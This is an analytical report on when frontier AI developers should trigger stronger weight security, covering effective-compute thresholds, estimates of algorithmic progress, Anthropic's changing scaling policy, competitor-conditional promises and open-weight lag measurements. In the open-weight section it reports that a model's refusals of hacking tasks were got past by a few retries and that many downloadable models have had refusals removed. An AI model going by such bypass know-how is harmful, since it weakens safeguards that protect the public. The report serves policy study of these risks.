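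The same review of the policy's first year found three other lapses. Anthropic completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It also replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, but weak elicitation reduces the buffer. If it makes a model appear to have half its real effective compute, a 6x buffer shrinks to 3x. Because that is less than the 4x interval between tests, a model could pass the dangerous capability level before it is tested again.

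Anthropic removed the 6x buffer from its policy that month, explaining in the changelog that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict confidently exactly how large the buffer needed to be. Instead, staff would argue that a model was far enough from a threshold and informally estimate how further scaling would change its abilities. Anthropic still required a new evaluation after a 4x increase in effective compute, but it extended the three-month limit to six months because frequent deadlines had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

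Anthropic has since dropped the interval too. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. None of these rules refers to effective compute. The policy still uses the concept in an example that explains when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. If progress normally amounts to a 9x effective scale-up in a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean about 81x in a year. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold has been hard to make measurable.

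OpenAI has also revised its framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a process centred on Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold at which it poses risks.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

A developer that wants to know how long a buffer will last, or a lawmaker who wants to lower a raw-compute threshold as methods improve, needs a figure for how fast algorithms are getting better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the best-known estimate. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Then they fitted a scaling law in which each model's parameters and training data count for more the later it appeared, as if better methods had enlarged both. Multiplying the enlarged figures by six gives effective compute, in the same way that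 the ordinary formula gives raw compute. The time that effective compute takes to double, *T*<sub>C</sub>, depends on the doubling times for parameters and data:

1/*T*<sub>C</sub> = 1/*T*<sub>N</sub> + 1/*T*<sub>D</sub>.

If better methods doubled the effective value of both every 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7x a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year. They tried around 90 versions of their model, and pooling the ten that predicted best gives a similar central estimate but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 256x to 1.6x a year.

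Companies raised their budgets and adopted better methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress over the whole period by about a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, and left out everything developers do after pre-training. Extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x, but they observed no gain that large between any two models in their data.

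In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports that estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability now range from 3x to 60x a year. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development, and argues that a fixed compute threshold must come down as methods improve. A developer can use these estimates to judge how soon a smaller run could match an existing model, but they are less useful for predicting how much better the next frontier model will be.

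### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that applies equally to small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models with and without particular improvements. Adding a set of well-known improvements to a small model from before the Transformer gave a combined gain of 7.9x, less than the 21.7x expected from multiplying the individual gains, so the improvements partly overlapped.

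They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it largely replaced, at different sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating these results to a typical large run of 2023, at about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, gives a gain of around 350x from switching designs. But most of the newer refinements to the Transformer helped about equally at every size tested.

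*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of the problem, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* doesn't change capability, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms, while doubling *T* quadruples it, so no single multiplier could describe both changes.

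A developer that relies on effective compute when planning a run may make this error in the worse direction, by underestimating the model's effective compute. It doesn't yet have the new model's loss, so it has to estimate the efficiency gain from small trial runs. Suppose the trials show a gain of 3x and the developer plans to use 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, for a forecast of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> effective FLOP. If the gain grows to 8x at full size, the model will reach 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and it will pass a threshold of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> halfway through a run that the developer expected to stay below it.

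Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from models of fewer than 30 million parameters. Their study covers methods only through 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. The evidence that most refinements work equally well at every size gives a developer reason to trust its small trials if it only makes small changes to its training method, but much less reason if it switches to a new architecture.

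### What the range does to a threshold

Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> effective FLOP and uses today's best method as the reference. The raw compute that reaches the threshold then falls every year, at a speed that depends on which estimate is right:

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Raw FLOP that reaches the threshold after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
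| 1.8x (low end of Ho and colleagues' main interval) | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2.7x (their central estimate) | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 6.3x (high end of their main interval) | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 60x (top of the range Barnett reports) | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

After two years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Heim and Koessler's 2024 price for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is about $70 million. At that price, a run that reached the threshold would cost about $22 million under the rule in the first row, which would cover well-funded companies, and $20,000 under the rule in the last row, which would cover university departments.

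The European Commission can change its threshold to account for better algorithms, but it can't determine from these estimates how large the change should be. A wrong guess will either leave developers of dangerous models with no legal duty to protect them, if progress is faster than assumed, or impose expensive security on thousands of harmless models, if it is slower. A developer is in a better position because it doesn't need an industry average. It can measure how much its new method improves on its old one, though with the errors described above.

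Limiting access to chips would do little to make algorithmic progress more predictable. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute to develop. These compute estimates are lower bounds, because papers rarely report failed experiments. Even so, a regulator that monitors only large training runs could miss the work that makes the next run much more efficient.

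### Abilities that loss doesn't capture

Loss on ordinary text was a reasonable measure of a model's capability when most of that capability came from pre-training. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems, which may not improve its predictions of ordinary text. Giving a model tools to run code and search the web lets it do far more, but doesn't change its weights or its loss. An effective-compute trigger that uses only loss could therefore miss the gains that made GPT-5 stronger than GPT-4.5.

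Anthropic's definition covered improvements in fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and its policy mentioned loss only as an example. A developer can instead use scores on coding or biology tests. It then has to estimate how much pre-training the old method would have needed to reach the same score, and that amount varies from test to test, as it did in Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning training. A new model might have five times its predecessor's effective compute in biology and 50 times as much in hacking, and averaging the two would hide the ability that matters most to a thief.

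The ratio may have no useful value for new abilities, including the dangerous ones a security trigger has to catch. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that by the end of the decade, matching a leading 2012 image classifier took 44 times less compute. They warned that the same comparison can give an astronomical number that means little when older methods couldn't realistically achieve the ability. If no feasible amount of compute would have let a 2020 method carry out a long cyberattack alone, a newer model that can do so has practically infinite effective compute on that task.

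### A private yardstick

The choice of reference method can determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, in which every token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2x when the same models are measured against an ordinary Transformer.

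A company could stay below a threshold, without falsifying anything, by adopting its latest method as the new reference with each generation. The measured gain would then restart from 1x each time. After three generations with a real gain of 3x each, the reported effective compute would be 27 times too low by the original standard. A company might also do this with good intentions, because its staff no longer maintain the old code and know the new method better.

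Outsiders would have difficulty checking a developer's effective compute. Cloud bills and chip counts give them some evidence about raw compute, but for effective compute they would also need the old method, its fitted curve, the test text and the new model's loss on it. Losses from different companies aren't comparable, since they depend on the data and on how each model splits text into tokens. Developers have commercial reasons to keep all of this secret, and publishing it would help competitors, and possibly thieves, copy their methods.

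A company that wanted others to trust the measure could give an independent auditor a fixed reference curve and test set and have the auditor calculate effective compute. It could also require protection whenever a run's raw or effective compute crossed the threshold, so that effective compute could tighten security but never relax it. Overestimating an efficiency gain would then lead to some unnecessary security, while underestimating it would leave the weights at least as well protected as under a raw-compute trigger with the same threshold.

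## Triggers set by distance from the most capable model

A frontier-relative trigger compares a model only with others that exist at the same time, so nobody has to guess how fast algorithms will get better. The reference point can be the largest training run so far, the developer's own last assessed model, or competitors' models. The choice matters because a developer knows much less about its competitors' models than about its own.

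### Distance from the largest training run

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* how many released models different compute thresholds would cover. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10<sup>26</sup>. They also forecast that a threshold set at one tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals spanning 6 to 35.

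These figures aren't directly comparable. The counts for fixed thresholds include every model released up to that date, while the relative count starts again each year. Subtracting each year's median from the next gives a rough count of new models on the same basis:

| New models in the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
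| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

In the forecast, the compute available for AI grows about fourfold a year, so the fixed thresholds cover more new models each year. A relative threshold rises with the largest run. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and developers spend 100 units of compute on training in one year. The largest run uses 20 units, so the threshold is 2. If the runs between 2 and 20 units, including the largest, use 90 units in total and average 6, there are 15 of them. The next year, total compute quadruples and is divided in the same proportions. The largest run now uses 80 units, and the runs between 8 and 80 use 360 units in total and average 24, so there are again 15.

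The stable count therefore depends on Kumar and Manning's assumption that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small runs roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The forecast's intervals contain all four numbers, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted the forecast to data that included those years.

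A steady number of models would help a regulator plan its staffing, but it is less useful for weight security because the threshold moves while a developer is building its protection. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period, and the rule applies to any model trained in that period that is at least a tenth as large. A developer would know the threshold three months ahead, but SL3 takes six to 12 months to build.

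A moving threshold is a bigger problem for weights that already exist. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, the model that is now the world's largest will be more than a factor of ten behind after 17 to 20 months. If the threshold also applied to stored weights, the developer could then stop protecting that model's weights, although a thief could do just as much with them as before. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

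One very large run could also raise the threshold for everyone. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which covers the earlier example of a run with 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If another company then uses 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and no longer covers the example, even if the new model is mediocre. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals used, which the leading companies don't publish. A regulator that collects these figures could announce the threshold without naming the company behind it.

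### Distance from the developer's last assessed model

A developer can compare a new model with its own earlier ones without outside information. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, for example, requires an extra risk analysis when the company releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, in a regular risk report or a system card (the document that accompanies a model's release).

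The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number or a test, so Anthropic decides what counts. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover substantive outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published the analyses it considered necessary without examining whether it should have published more.

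This rule leads only to a publication, whereas the 2023 warning tests could stop a training run or require stronger weight security. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticised the February 2026 version for having no mechanism to block a release. He also thought three to six months was a long time between risk reports for a company that releases models every two months, although the extra analyses partly reassured him.

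### Margins on a capability index

A developer could define "significantly" with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Suppose that the best score rises by about 15 points a year. A margin of 5 points then equals

12 × 5 / 15 = 4 months of progress.

If a company had to reassess its security whenever a new model scored 5 points above the last one it assessed, it would do so about three times a year. A rule requiring it to protect every model within 5 points of the best one would cover models up to four months behind the frontier.

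The same margin lasts for less time when progress speeds up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the index at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Applying those multipliers to 15 points a year gives the following:

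| Pace of progress | Points a year | Time for 5 points | Margin for six months' notice | Margin for 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 4.0 months | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| 1.5x | 22.5 | 2.7 months | 11.3 points | 22.5 points |
| 1.9x | 28.5 | 2.1 months | 14.3 points | 28.5 points |
| 2.8x | 42 | 1.4 months | 21 points | 42 points |

Even if the pace of progress stays the same, a 5-point margin gives a company too little time to build SL3. The company could define its margin in months instead of points, but it would then have to forecast that pace.

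The result also depends on which earlier model the company uses for comparison. Suppose each new model scores 4 points more than the last. None exceeds its predecessor by 5 points, but the third scores 12 points more than the model for which the company last set its security. Anthropic's baseline moves up each time it publishes an analysis, which makes sense for deciding whether the public needs another analysis. For a security trigger, the baseline should be the model for which the company last set its security.

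No margin on a general index can show where danger begins, because a model could gain only 2 points overall and still become much better at hacking. A developer that uses an index to plan its security also has to predict the score.

### The 2023 rule against counting rivals' models

In 2023, Anthropic decided that competitors' models should not lower its standards. It measured a model's danger against what people could already do with resources such as search engines and textbooks. The required safety level could fall if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available. But to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic would not count information that became more available because of other companies' language models. If a rival released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable Anthropic model would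 still have needed ASL-3 protection.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the policy's emergency exception through the later versions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader and applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in making the case for US government action.

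Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It will keep its ASL-3 security whatever competitors do, but it lists SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace.

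In those recommendations, the necessary weight security also depends on who is bound by an industry-wide safety regime. Developers would protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, but members wouldn't need to protect theirs from each other. This could save a lot of money if all the leading developers joined. But if one member cheated or withdrew, the others would be badly exposed for the months they would need to build the missing protection.

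### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's current policy makes different promises for three competitive situations:

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
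| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The first two promises would therefore not apply to a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at AI research.

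thezvi points out that the list omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safeguards. He presumes that the company would continue as long as it considered its own safeguards sufficiently better. Anthropic says that it may still act cautiously in cases the list doesn't cover and would strongly consider a pause, but neither statement obliges it to do anything.

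A company's lead may also be too short for it to build much security. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that stopped to build SL3 would probably lose the lead before it finished, which would end its promise to delay. SL4 is harder to build, and Anthropic thinks highly capable models would probably need it.

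These promises became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the automated-research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, but it didn't identify those models or say when it expected them. If one of them is imminent, Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

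It is hard to agree on whether a relative threshold has been crossed, even with access to a company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already, in July, crossed the threshold of progress at least twice as fast as the baseline. Zinner reports that Anthropic's public account put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold. To apply the promises about competitors, Anthropic would have to make a similar judgement about companies whose data it can't see.

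### Marginal risk

Competitors can also affect Anthropic's decisions through what it calls marginal risk analysis, an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the dangers that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to continue, its risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

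A simple calculation shows why the argument is tempting. Suppose that five companies have equally dangerous models, each with an independent 10% chance of theft in a year. The chance that thieves steal at least one is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%.

If one company reduces its own chance to 1%, the total falls only from 41% to 35%. If all five do so, it falls to 5%. Each company can truthfully say that its own protection makes only a modest difference, but if they all forgo protection for that reason, the risk stays at 41%.

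In the example, a company reduces the total risk by improving its security even if its competitors don't improve theirs. The reduction is about 6 percentage points when the other four companies are weak, compared with about 9 points when they are already strong, so the competitors' weakness removes about a third of the benefit. It would remove more if thieves who failed at one company moved on to the next, and less if some of them wanted a particular company's model.

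Williams and Freund think that keeping a pause commitment with an escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer openly conditional promises to promises a company won't keep. But the incentive remains wherever a company can justify continuing by pointing to its rivals. Anthropic's approval rule makes that argument harder to use casually, but it doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company's governance. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequate countermeasures.

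### Models that outsiders can't see

The most capable model in the world may be unreleased. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one.

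Leaving out unreleased models can change the measured pace of progress. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Outsiders depend on each company to reveal that such models exist, as Anthropic did when its *Risk Report* (2026) covered one called Model 2.

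Secrecy about unreleased models is fairly harmless for a rule that protects every model within 5 points of the best. If the best released model scores 160 and an unreleased one scores 168, a threshold based on released models is 155 instead of 163. The rule still protects the unreleased model, along with any models between 155 and 163 that it was not intended to cover.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for promises that depend on having a lead. A developer that knows its rivals keep their best models private can hardly have clear evidence that none of them will soon match its own. It could therefore conclude in good faith that the promise to delay never applies. Embedded evaluators with access to several companies could compare their models, but they would need permission to share information about one company's unreleased models with another.

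### Who moves first

If two companies each promise to adopt SL4 once the other does, both can keep their promises while staying at SL2 forever, because neither has to move first. A promise to match the best safeguard in the industry likewise has no effect until someone improves on the current best.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can adopt a responsible practice on its own and put pressure on others to follow. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. His evidence is his own recruiting experience. Competitors can see a hiring policy or a published safety method more easily than they can see how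 well a company guards its weights.

Anthropic has since shown that a company can accept some delay without waiting for its competitors. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the protection of its weights. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. At 15 points a year, a six-week delay sets a company back about 1.7 points on the index, or about 3.3 points at 1.9 times that pace. A company that had to build SL3 from nothing would face a delay at least four times as long.

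### Falling behind with a dangerous model

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a competitor releases a better one. If a trigger based on distance from the frontier lets the older model's owner relax its security, a thief who can't steal the better model has an easier target that can still help make the weapon.

A narrow margin would leave many such targets. Amodei estimates, according to Mathur, that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. At 15 points a year, that gap is 7.5 to 15 points, so a 5-point margin would exclude Chinese models. It would also exclude an American company's model about four months after the company stopped keeping up with the leader.

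A developer can avoid this by using the relative threshold only to add protection. It would strengthen security for any model near the frontier or above a fixed level of capability, and keep that security in place after competitors overtook the model. It would relax the security only if it had evidence that stealing the weights had become less useful, for example because anyone could download an equally capable model.

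## Open-weight models as a baseline for security

A thief who wants help with hacking gains little by stealing a closed model if a free open-weight model is just as good at it. On this view, weights need protection against misuse only when the model is more capable than the best open-weight model. This is a frontier-relative trigger, measured from the best open-weight model instead of the best model that exists. It could spare developers the cost of strong security for their older and smaller models. The EU's Code of Practice already contains a version of it.

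### The argument and its premises

The argument needs four premises:

- The downloadable model is at least as capable as the closed one in every field where misuse would be dangerous.
- People can misuse the downloaded model as freely as they could misuse a stolen one.
- The closed model isn't a better starting point for further training.
- The only purpose of the security is to prevent additional misuse.

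In a single field, the capability that a theft adds is

max(0, *s* − *o*),

where *s* is the closed model's ability and *o* is that of the best downloadable model. If the closed model scores 60 on a hacking test and the open-weight model scores 70, stealing the closed one adds nothing. If the closed model scores 75, the theft adds 5 points.

There is good evidence that people can misuse downloaded models freely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that a few retries got past the refusals. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that its safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive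 cyber operations. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 8,000 models come up in a search for "abliterated", a term for removing a model's refusals, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The argument is about the harm a theft would add, so it can hold even when the downloadable model is itself dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A company can't prevent such attacks by guarding its own equally capable closed model.

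### Exemptions in EU and US rules

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers weight protection, exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption covers the whole commitment, including the controls on insiders.

The chapter defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so on a literal reading the downloadable model must also have systemic risk. That usually means more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, so neither would count unless the Commission had designated it on other grounds. The chapter also tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of their purpose,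 which supports a broader reading, because a criminal can misuse a free model whether or not it exceeds the threshold.

Companies have to be careful when they copy the exemption into their own policies. The Code exempts a model from weight security as soon as a single downloadable model surpasses it. A sample framework from METR (2025) instead applies weight security to models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight ...". Read literally, this covers any model that matches even one weak open-weight model, which would include almost all models.

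The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2025), treated open-weight models differently in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the department later withdrew. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but not weights freely available to the public. The rule's security guidelines for data centres also stated that they did not restrict the intentional publication of weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign data centre but not to publish them.

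This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a licence can't keep a file from a foreign government that can download it. But the publication exemption applied only to the published model and depended on its owner's decision to publish it, whereas the EU exemption lets a company stop protecting a closed model because another company has published a better one.

### How to show that a model is inferior

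The EU chapter doesn't define "inferior". Its glossary specifies only that such comparisons are between single versions of each model. The closest thing to a test is in an appendix on "similarly safe or safer" models, for which developers can skip some evaluations and reporting. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than a reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, and must leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

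For weight security, a developer would run the same tests on its own model and an open-weight model, which is easy because the open-weight model is free to download. The developer should test its own model without refusals, because a thief can remove them. Testing the released version could make a dangerous model look less capable than the open-weight one just because it refused to answer.

The comparison also depends on how much elicitation each model gets. A developer that wants the exemption has an incentive to get the best possible results from the open-weight model and mediocre ones from its own. An outside evaluator could give both models the same tools, compute and fine-tuning.

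A developer might also find that no single open-weight model beats its own in every field. Suppose the closed model scores 60 in hacking and 50 in biology, while one open-weight model scores 75 and 30 and another scores 50 and 60. A criminal can download both and use the better one for each task, so stealing the closed model adds little. The Code waives security only if at least one open-weight model is superior, so it would probably still require security here. This is cautious, and reasonable if an attack requires both abilities in the same model.

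### How far open-weight models lag

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the frontier on average, according to Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the strongest model at the time was not significantly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations.

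That is a sensible way to ask whether an open-weight model might have caught up, but too generous for deciding whether to leave a closed model unprotected. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months. A security exemption should require the open-weight model to come out ahead in nearly all the recalculations, which would make the lag longer still. The average gap was 8 points, and at 15 points a year that also works out to

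12 × 8 / 15 = 6.4 months.

Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. The index also leaves out models that closed-model companies haven't released.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June 2026, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model was 9 points ahead of it by then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, cites external data for a lag of four to eight months.

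AISI ran its own tests of cyber ability. One set had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the other tests, models had to attack, on their own, simulated networks that nobody was defending. The main example was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

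AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. It says the results don't extend beyond cyber abilities, so they don't establish a lag for biological weapons. It also says the results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

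| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, if the open-weight model might have caught up | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, same period | General ability, if the open-weight model has the higher estimate | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months |
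| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from an index of cyber ability on which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. The figure is higher than AISI's result for short tasks, but the two methods differ too much to conclude that the gap has widened.

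### Closed models above and below the baseline in late 2026

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's models commercially successful. A newly finished frontier model would still be well above the open-weight baseline. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but also trailed the closed models by a wide margin.

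Older closed models are more likely to qualify for relaxed security. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scores 143 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152, so Opus 4 is probably less capable in general. Opus 4 could still be better at helping someone make a biological weapon, so Anthropic would have to compare the two models on that before relaxing Opus 4's security.

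### How long a stolen model stays ahead

If open-weight models take *G* months to match a closed model after its release, and a thief steals the finished weights *p* months before release, the theft gives an advantage for

*G* + *p* months.

For a theft after release, *p* is negative. The following table applies this to the measured lags:

| Lag | Stolen two months before release | Stolen on release day | Stolen two months after release |
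|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10 months | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |

The first column of results is most relevant to weight security, because developers often test their best models and use them internally before release. If they keep a model private longer, the thief's advantage grows by the same amount.

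Attackers can do serious harm in a few months. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Stealing a model on its release day would give one group of attackers those abilities four to seven months early. This head start could matter less for a biological weapon that took years to develop, since the attacker could switch to an open-weight model along the way, though it could matter more if the attacker used the stolen model to solve a hard step early on.

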